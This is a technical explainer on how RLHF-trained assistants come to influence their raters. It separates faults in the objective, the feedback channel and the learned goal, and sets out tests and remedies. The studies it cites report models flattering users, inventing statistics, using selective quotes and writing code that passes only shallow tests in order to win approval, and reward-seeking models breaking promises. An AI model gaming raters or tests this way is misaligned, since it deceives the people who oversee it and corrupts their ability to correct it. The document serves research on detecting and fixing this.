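# Choosing a remedy when an AI model influences its raters: faults in the objective, the feedback channel or the learned goal

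## How a model comes to influence its raters, and the three places the fault can lie

Companies that build AI chat assistants train them partly on human judgement, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and say which they prefer, the developer converts those preferences into a score, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. The method is useful because most people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes one good. However, a model can earn a high score either by answering better or by winning raters over to a worse answer, for example with flattery or a confident tone.

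When a model influences its raters, the fault can lie in three places. The ratings may reward the wrong thing, the model's answers may distort the judgement of people who would otherwise judge well, or the model may have learned to pursue approval itself, whatever the ratings now reward. Developers have several remedies, but a remedy for one fault can leave the others untouched, so they have to identify the fault before choosing a remedy.

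### From ratings to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that already writes fluently. The developer samples two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. A rater is a person whose judgement of an answer feeds into training, or a second model that stands in for such a person. The developer collects many of these choices and trains a reward model to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe, in which the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text.

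Write $r(x, y)$ for the number it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons, turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It doesn't take into account why they made those choices, so if they reliably pick the warmer answer, the reward model learns to give warmer answers higher scores.

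The developer then trains the policy, which is the assistant itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal of this stage as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second penalizes the policy $\pi$ for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The number $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure, and a larger $\beta$ lets the policy move further from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to raise its score. At this stage the policy trains against predictions of what raters would say, and people rate its answers again only if the developer collects new ratings.

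*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward, $R^*$, is what the developers want, such as correctness as judged by experts with ample time, but it is too expensive to use at scale. The human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what individual raters give under time pressure. They take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The learned reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the only one that training optimises. It is a cheap automatic substitute for the human rating, usually a reward model, and it inherits the raters' weaknesses and may add mistakes of its own.

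Wen and colleagues tested how far the true reward, the human rating and the learned reward can diverge in a programming experiment. The true reward was whether a program passed all of a problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The human rating came from students who had ten minutes per program. The learned reward used only the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot had mostly checked programs by writing a few easy tests themselves. It correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one student's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). After the model was trained on this reward, students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were barely more correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

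### Influence and sycophancy

Rater influence occurs when a model raises its ratings by affecting the rater's judgement rather than by giving better answers. The model need not intend this. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the human evaluator believe it had grasped the object. The hand did not need to understand how people see, because training reinforced whatever movements won approval.

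With chat assistants, the most common form of this influence is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or praising a user when correction or qualification is called for. Agreement is often right, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that a model should affirm a valid claim, respect a genuine preference and acknowledge a real experience. They therefore grade the user's claim before the reply, using seven labels that include separate ones for contested questions, matters of faith or value, and private experiences that no outsider can check. They count a reply as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correction, and as inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid claim.

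Shapira and colleagues give a narrower definition that suits mathematics. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer endorses the user's stance and 0 if it does not. The sycophancy of a policy is then its average agreement on prompts where that stance is false:

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[A(x,y)]$$

Both definitions exclude errors from ignorance, which the model makes even when the user has hinted at no view. They also separate the fault from raw agreement, because a developer who measures how often the model agrees with users and trains it to agree less will end up with an assistant that argues with people who are right.

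### One wrong proof, three faults

In an invented example, a student tells a tutoring assistant that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every positive whole number $n$, and offers as proof the values for $n = 1$ to $10$, which are all prime. Ten cases don't prove the claim for every $n$, and it is false because $n = 40$ gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The assistant tells the student that the proof is excellent.

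Suppose the developer's guidelines tell raters to favour replies that encourage the student. The rater notices the gap but still scores the praise above a correction, as instructed. This is an objective failure, meaning that the ratings or instructions reward the wrong thing even when the model has influenced no one. The remedy is to rewrite the guidelines and gather ratings that favour correction when the student is wrong.

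Now suppose the guidelines ask for correctness and the rater is a competent mathematician who would find the gap in the proof in a minute if left alone with it. The assistant's reply describes the argument, in a textbook's tone, as a complete verification by cases, and the mathematician, who has forty more replies to rate, accepts this. This is a channel failure because the model's behaviour changes the judgement that reaches training, even though the rater would otherwise judge well. The remedy is decoupled feedback, which is collected so that an answer cannot alter its own score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops one such procedure.

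Finally, suppose that the guidelines were sound and the raters accurate, but that nearly every proof in the training data happened to be correct. Praise was then nearly always the right reply, so the assistant could earn high ratings either by assessing the proof or by trying to win the student's approval, and it learned to do the latter. The developer now tells it that an automatic checker will score its answers for correctness alone, and it still praises the ten cases. This is a goal failure, because the model has learned to pursue approval itself, even where the training signal would not reward it. The remedy is an alignment audit, a structured investigation of what the model is pursuing, followed by further training aimed at that one disposition.

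The student sees the same reply whichever fault produced it, so a developer cannot identify which one it was from a transcript and needs tests to tell the faults apart.

Goal failure can be defined by a model's behaviour, without attributing desires to software. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines its version of the problem as a model receiving correct feedback in training and keeping its skills in a new situation, but acting there as if it were pursuing some other goal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner, so when the experimenters swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, it followed that bot too and accumulated penalties, although it could observe its own reward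 throughout.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of a related fault in language models. The researchers studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a training run aimed at capabilities and without safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, meaning whatever process scores its output. Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore trained one copy of a snapshot on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and another on documents in which it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise. A late snapshot broke the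 promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second, compared with 40% and 24% for an early snapshot. Over the course of training, the model's behaviour had come to depend more on its beliefs about the grader, which is good reason for developers to examine the learned goal in its own right.

The tutor in the example is not quite a reward-seeker in this sense, though. A thorough reward-seeker, told that only correctness counts, would correct the proof because doing so would now raise its score. The tutor seeks approval even when approval doesn't affect its score. Telling a model how its answers will be scored therefore reveals a model that flatters out of habit, but it can make a reward-seeker look honest.

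### Two categories or three

This three-way division is a working tool, and researchers dispute it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues name two sources of misalignment. One is specification gaming, where the reward or the training data gives the system incentives its designers did not want. The other is goal misgeneralization. Their scheme has no separate category for a model persuading a rater, which would fall under flawed specification. Sycophancy appears on both sides of their analysis. One possible cause they list is that raters gave better feedback to answers matching their own views. Another is that some part of the model infers the user's sentiment and lets it affect the evaluation. They also warn that bad training inputs and flawed cognition may not be cleanly separable.

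Within the first category, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward tampering, which is inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, from gaming a badly designed reward. Feedback tampering is influence on the feedback that trains a reward function. They suggest that social media algorithms may already do something similar, if they do sway users' emotions to collect more likes. In their notation, the system observes a reward $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ is the current reward function, while the designers intend $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. A system that tampers with the reward function changes $\Theta_t$ by its own actions, but a system can game a faulty $\Theta_t$ without changing it. Their proposed solutions, discussed later, try to remove the incentive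 to tamper.

The disagreement is only about whether influence on the rater deserves its own category. None of these researchers denies that learned goals can go wrong separately. Everitt and colleagues treat their whole subject as a problem with the training process and leave misgeneralized goals to others, and Everitt is also a core contributor to the Google DeepMind paper.

The argument for two categories is that the method of collecting feedback is part of the specification. If a confident tone can sway the rater, the developer specified the task badly by relying on that rater. Krakovna, Everitt and colleagues take this view and count tampering as one of the challenges within specification gaming. They observe that any specification has a physical form, which may consist of "preferences stored in the head of a human". They imagine a traffic system that keeps its users happy partly by giving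 good directions and partly by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. In that example, it is unclear where serving users' preferences stops and changing them begins.

It is useful to distinguish the three faults because they need different repairs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a better reward model would in principle solve gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. In the tutoring example, new guidelines would not help the mathematician, who was already trying to reward correctness. If the guidelines themselves prize encouragement, decoupled feedback does not help, because a rater who follows them will favour praise however the developer collects the score.

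Still, it can be hard to tell gaming from tampering in particular cases. The tutor's confident tone changes what the mathematician believes about the proof, but not his standards. That resembles what Everitt and colleagues call tampering with the input to the reward function, which they describe as a kind of gaming. But his mistaken rating then trains the reward model, which looks like feedback tampering. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a study of models that learn to manipulate users for good ratings, uses the term "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values. It acknowledges that either description fits the mathematics. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses four levels, and places sycophancy and manipulation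 of the judge on different ones.

The case for treating faults in the feedback channel as a separate category is strong when there is a fact about what the rater would have said without the influence. With a proof, we can find this out by asking the rater to judge it without the assistant's commentary. The case is weak for tasks like advising someone on whether to change careers, where there may be no such fact because any useful answer shapes the view by which the person then judges it.

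Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is an awkward case for a different reason. The model misled the students who rated it, but its scores during training came from two easy tests, not from people. By the definitions above, the fault in training was an objective failure, and the influence on human raters resulted from it. A developer who saw only that the students were misled might well choose decoupled feedback, when the test suite needed repair.

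It can be just as hard to tell a fault in the objective from a fault in the learned goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Its training may have included few harmful questions, so that it learned to be informative even when a question was harmful, which would be a fault in the learned goal. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred such answers, which would be a fault in the objective. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that raters had split on these questions, and the paper leaves the case undecided.

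## Tests to run before choosing a remedy

A developer whose model flatters its raters can narrow down the cause with three tests. It makes sense to start by retraining the model on trusted ratings, because the result shows whether the original ratings are at fault. The second test keeps the guidelines fixed and compares raters who have seen the model's persuasion with raters who haven't, which separates an objective failure from a channel failure. The third looks for a goal failure by checking whether the model still seeks approval when approval brings no reward. A model can have more than one fault, so a clear result from one test is not a reason to skip the others.

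### Replace the ratings and retrain

Trusted ratings come as close to the true reward as the developer can afford. For the tutoring assistant, several mathematicians could check each proof with no time limit. That costs too much for a full training run, so the developer would use a smaller set of prompts, or a subject with an answer key. The prompts should come from the original training data. If the developer changes the prompts as well as the ratings, they cannot tell which change affected the result.

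Comparing the old and new ratings before retraining can show whether retraining is likely to help. If they agree almost everywhere, retraining will change very little and the fault probably lies elsewhere. This would happen in the version of the tutoring example where nearly every proof in the training data was correct, so raters were right to rate praise highly. If the old ratings favour agreement with users who are wrong, the reward model probably has a reward tilt, meaning it scores agreeing with those users above correcting them, and retraining is worth the money.

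Ideally, the developer retrains the model twice, once from a checkpoint (a saved copy) that predates any training on ratings and once from the current model.

- If neither run produces a flattering model, the old ratings were at fault, through either the objective or the channel.
- If the fresh run is clean but the continued run still flatters, the old ratings taught the model something that better ratings no longer correct, which points towards a goal failure.
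- If both runs flatter, the behaviour probably came from training data that the model saw before anyone rated its answers, or the prompts rarely punish flattery.

The best-known experiment of this kind is the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues. In its programming half, approval rose while the programs barely improved. The other half used reading comprehension questions. Each was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and had two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already settled the correct answers, so the true reward was known.

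The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small model even then, against two different reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about these passages, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers had hired 45 people but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, especially anyone who just agreed with the model, so the remaining raters were, if anything, harder to fool than ordinary ones.

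Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the specialised reward model and by 9.4 points with the general one, while accuracy hardly changed. The clearest change was in the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approved. It rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialised reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes after training, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since the reading raters used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540).

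The raters' comments suggest how the trained model persuaded them. Before training, the model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were coherent, and it supported them with made-up statistics or selective quotations from the passage. In one programming example, the trained model's code passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, while the untrained model's code failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full tests.

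An appendix to the paper reports what amounts to the trusted-ratings test. The researchers retrained the models on the true reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy now improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards, and in programming, the raters' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. Since the same training method misled people much less when it used the true reward, the problem lay mainly in the flawed rewards.

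### What a later replication changed

That conclusion now needs a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the training setup withheld information that both the model and the reward model scoring it needed. The program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

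Using the original code, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full story, which meant switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with a drop in accuracy.

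The missing text explains only part of the original result. When the team removed the text again but kept the newer model and new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore also depended on an old model or an old prompt, and the team lacked the computing budget to find out which. They also did not repeat the study with human raters or retest the specialised reward model. In programming, they found a milder version of the same problem, with about 30% of task descriptions cut short, but did not retrain a model to measure the effect.

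Wen and colleagues told the team that they limited the information deliberately, since real raters lack the time to read everything. That is true of many raters, but the paper doesn't mention it and presents the setup as ordinary practice. The false positive rates are still valid measurements of how those models affected those people, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

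Anyone running the test should first check that the model has enough information to find the right answer and that the judge has enough to recognise it. If a developer skips this check and retrains on trusted ratings with the stories still cut short, the model can't learn to answer correctly, so it may go on bluffing. The developer could easily mistake that for a goal failure when the cause is a setting in the code.

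### Compare raters with and without the persuasion

Training on the true reward helped in Wen and colleagues' study, but this doesn't show whether the fault was in the objective or the channel. The change replaced a poor standard of correctness with a good one, which would repair a fault in the objective. It also stopped the arguments from affecting the score, because the true reward in the reading task depended only on which option the model chose, and this would repair a fault in the channel.

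The case for an objective failure in the programs also applies to the reading task. No human rated answers during training there either, and the model was trained to write arguments that scored well with a fixed reward model that could not see the story.

The evidence for a channel failure comes from the people who judged the answers afterwards. They were paid to be accurate and were not told to reward anything else. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times, and only its argument can have changed. The 24-point rise in the false positive rate is therefore good evidence that the arguments affected the raters' judgement.

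Even so, it isn't clear how the raters would have done without any argument. Many of the untrained model's arguments were incoherent, which may have warned people that the answer was wrong. In that case, 41.0% is lower than the rate at which people would have chosen the wrong option on their own, and part of the rise came from removing that warning. A third group of raters, who saw the passage, the question and the chosen option with no argument, would have provided a baseline.

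That group is the core of the second test. The developer assigns raters at random to two groups and gives both the same guidelines. The exposed group sees the model's whole answer. The unexposed group sees the same conclusion without the explanation, the compliments or the confident tone. For the tutoring assistant, unexposed raters would see the student's ten cases and the bare verdict that the proof is valid. If $a$ is the share of answers that raters approve, the effect of exposure is

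$$I_{\text{wrong}} = a^{\text{exposed}}_{\text{wrong}} - a^{\text{unexposed}}_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad I_{\text{right}} = a^{\text{exposed}}_{\text{right}} - a^{\text{unexposed}}_{\text{right}}$$

Both numbers matter because an explanation can inform raters as well as persuade them. A useful explanation helps raters accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so $I_{\text{right}}$ is positive and $I_{\text{wrong}}$ is negative. An explanation that persuades raters regardless of correctness makes both positive. A developer who measured only the right answers would see approval rise in either case and might conclude that the explanations were helping.

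The results read as follows, when the answers are known to be wrong:

- If exposed raters approve them and unexposed raters reject them, the fault is in the channel.
- If both groups approve them, the fault is in the objective. It then helps to ask some unexposed raters to ignore the guidelines and judge correctness alone. If they now spot the errors, the guidelines are to blame, and if they don't, the raters need more time or expertise.
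- If both groups reject them, the ratings are sound on these answers, and the developer should look at the reward model's own mistakes or at what the model has learned.

Ratings are noisy, so a small difference between the groups may be due to chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale. The paper suggests asking people to rate the same item again and showing items in random order, and both are easy to add here. With approval near 50% and 100 independent judgements in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 10. With 400 in each group, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. Several judgements by one person are not independent, so a real test would need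 more judgements than this.

Comparing people's conclusions is also better than having them check the answer sentence by sentence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the decisions people made in a marketplace task after talking to an AI assistant. After RLHF, the harm from paltering, which means misleading people with selected truths, nearly doubled, making it the most damaging of the techniques studied. Every sentence in such an answer may be accurate, so a fact-checker could pass it even though it leaves the reader worse off.

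This test gives a rough indication at best for essays or career advice, where the explanation is the answer. A developer could replace the model's version with someone else's plain rewrite, but the rewrite may also drop something valuable.

### Put the model where approval earns nothing

The third test examines the model rather than its raters. The developer sets up a situation in which winning approval cannot raise the score, makes this clear to the model, and checks whether it keeps flattering. The tutoring example used an automatic checker for this. It also helps to ask the model how its answer will be scored, because a model that misunderstood the setup would keep flattering too.

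If the flattery stops, the model was responding to what it believed the scoring rewarded. Its learned goal may still be at fault, since a model that seeks reward would also stop. The developer should therefore also test the opposite condition by telling the model that only the student's satisfaction counts, and see whether it goes back to praising bad proofs. If the flattery continues when approval earns nothing, the two main explanations are a goal failure and a way of talking that the model picked up from its training data.

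The way a developer counts flattery can also distort the result, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show for multiple-choice questions. They measure how far ahead the model's own answer $\hat a$ is of another option $x$, first on the bare question and then after someone has suggested $x$:

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

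The model can switch to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one model gives its answer a probability of 60% and the suggested option 30%, a gap of 0.69, while another gives them 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.55. A push of 1 makes the first model switch but not the second, although the user's opinion influenced both equally.

Later stages of training tend to make models more certain of their answers. Across the model families that Yao and colleagues studied, training after the base stage multiplied the favourite answer's lead by between two and twenty. A developer who counts changed answers before and after a repair could therefore see an improvement when the model has only become more certain, which would also make its wrong answers harder to change. The developer can avoid this mistake by comparing the size of the push, or by comparing questions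 on which the model was equally sure to begin with.

### A habit from earlier data can look like a goal

A model can learn to flatter before anyone rates its answers, so flattery that persists when approval is not rewarded may not be evidence of a goal. Training usually begins with predicting ordinary text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning, the model then learns to imitate example answers, with no rating involved. Preference training comes only after that, through RLHF or a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

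*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each of these stages in three families of open models, using three benchmarks. In SycEval, the model answers mathematical and medical questions and is then challenged, sometimes with an invented journal citation. The score below is how often it abandons a correct answer. The Perez benchmark describes a person with certain opinions and measures how often the model agrees with that person. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and measures behaviour such as validating someone other people judged to be in the wrong.

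| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
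| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, so results for the other two families hardly fit the usual view that preference training makes models sycophantic. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez benchmark, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that normally scores answers with automatic checks.

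Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, confirmed that strengthening or weakening it changed the models' behaviour, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three families. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. I would treat this evidence with some caution, because the top datasets are full of words like "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may reflect friendliness as well as sycophancy, and because strengthening the pattern barely affected OLMo 3.

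The study has other limits. The models are small, and the Perez benchmark counts agreement on matters of opinion, where there may be nothing to correct. The chosen answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data did favour sycophancy somewhat. Stronger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so a habit that one developer's model copied from its examples may have started as a fault in another developer's ratings.

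However, a developer can't assume that the cause will be visible as flattering examples in the dataset. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B emerged at the preference stage. Training the SFT model to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that DPO did. Six other methods that learn from the contrast between better and worse answers all produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect.

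The two groups may partly be measuring different things. Yao and colleagues separate deferring to a claim in the question from dropping an answer when the user objects. All the base models they tested deferred to claims, and gave a professor's claims more weight than an unreliable stranger's. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while every later checkpoint gave way more often. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way most often straight after SFT, and less often after DPO. In OLMo 2, they gave way more often after every stage. Giving way to objections can therefore appear before preference training starts.

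Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages and found that models usually began yielding to users, including under pushback, before SFT and preference training. Unlike Yao and colleagues, they wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so the model had not produced the answer being challenged. In OLMo 3 7B, a user's opposing opinion initially raised the chance of a reversal by 24 points more than a neutral remark did. The gap grew to 59 points within 2,000 training steps of the developers adding instruction-style data, long before any preference training. This fits the idea of a copied habit well.

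However, Huang and Cai also found that averages can hide the effects of later training, because two versions of a model may give way equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions a finished model would give way on, after allowing for answers it changed without any pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predictions from the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for predictions from a model trained from the same base by another route. The base models predicted little. An unchanged average, like many of those in Yang and colleagues' results, therefore doesn't prove that preference training had no effect on the behaviour.

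A developer who finds persistent flattery should run the same prompts on the checkpoint from before preference training and compare the answers question by question. If that checkpoint already flatters on the same questions, a habit is the simpler explanation, because nothing had yet rewarded the model for approval. A goal is more plausible if the flattery is new, and more plausible still if the model changes tactics when its usual ones stop working. For example, a tutor with a habit of writing "excellent proof" should lose the phrase if the developer trains it away, whereas a tutor that pursues approval might start hiding the gap in the proof or steering the student towards easier problems. Looking inside the model can add evidence but does not replace these tests, since a detector that Wen and colleagues tried on their misleading programs did little better than chance.

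### Matching the diagnosis to a remedy

The table includes copied habits as well as the three faults because they can produce the same result as a goal failure in the third test but need a different remedy. The last column is mostly inferred from how each fault works, because few experiments have deliberately applied the wrong remedy.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Evidence for it | What to expect from the wrong remedy |
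|---|---|---|---|
| Objective failure | Rewrite the guidelines, or give raters and reward models the time and information they lack, then collect new ratings | Flattery disappears after retraining on trusted ratings, and raters approve wrong answers even without the model's persuasion | Decoupled feedback costs more and collects the same bad ratings. Targeted training helps until the next round of training on those ratings |
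| Channel failure | Decoupled feedback | Flattery disappears after retraining on trusted ratings, and raters judge well until they see the model's persuasion | New guidelines change little, because raters were already trying to reward the right thing. Approval keeps rising, so the developer may think the model is improving |
| Goal failure | Alignment audit, then targeted training | Flattery survives better ratings, continues where approval earns nothing, was weak or absent before preference training, and takes new forms when old ones fail | New guidelines or decoupled feedback improve behaviour on the prompts that raters see, while the model still seeks approval elsewhere |
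| Copied habit | Clean the SFT or earlier data and retrain from an earlier checkpoint | The model flattered on the same questions before preference training, and does so in familiar phrases even where approval earns nothing | An audit spends effort looking for a goal that isn't there. New ratings may suppress the habit, but it returns whenever the developer trains another model on the same data |

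## How a small bias in ratings grows, and what a penalty can cancel

When retraining on trusted ratings removes the flattery, the old ratings were at fault. Collecting better ones is the obvious cure but is slow and expensive, so it helps to know how much harm a given bias does and whether correcting the reward would cancel it more cheaply. Shapira and colleagues analyzed both questions mathematically. A preference for agreement that looks mild in the ratings can come to dominate the trained model's behavior. A penalty can stop that growth, but it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and correcting one bias in a reward can make another worse.

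### From a gap in reward to a change in behaviour

For a fixed reward, the goal of RLHF, a high score without moving too far from the starting model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}, \qquad Z_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight $e^{\beta r}$, and $Z_\beta$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 55 at $\beta = 4$. In this idealized form, training adds no new answers and only makes some of the model's existing ones more common at the expense of the rest.

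The agreement rate after training is therefore a weighted average, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A\,e^{\beta r}]/Z_\beta$, where $A$ is again 1 for an answer that endorses the user's claim and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the original rate, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A]$, leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\ e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_\beta}$$

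When the user is wrong, this is the change in sycophancy. It is positive if the starting model's agreeing answers carry more weight on average than its corrections, and negative if they carry less. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree, and the agreeing and correcting answers have average weights $m_1$ and $m_0$, the change is $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z_\beta$.

Under weak optimization, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change simplifies to

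$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \text{mean reward of agreeing answers} - \text{mean reward of correcting answers}$$

Light training increases sycophancy on a prompt if the reward model gives agreement a higher average score than correction. This is the mean-gap condition. The gap $\Delta$ between the two averages is the reward tilt on that prompt.

Take the student with the faulty proof again. Suppose the starting model praises the proof 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time, and the reward model gives every reply that praises the proof 0.5 points more than every correction. With a constant gap like this, the exact formula becomes a rule about odds:

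$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\beta\Delta}$$

The odds that the model praises the bad proof start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. At $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, which raises the odds to 1.10, or 52% praise. At $\beta = 4$ the multiplier is $e^{2} = 7.39$, which raises the odds to 4.93, or 83% praise. The multiplier depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the gap, so whether a gap of 0.5 is small depends on how hard the developer will optimize.

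Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident in its own knowledge has little to amplify, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. That protection weakens as $\beta$ increases. With the same gap, a model that initially praises the proof only 2% of the time does so 3% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but 13% at $\beta = 4$.

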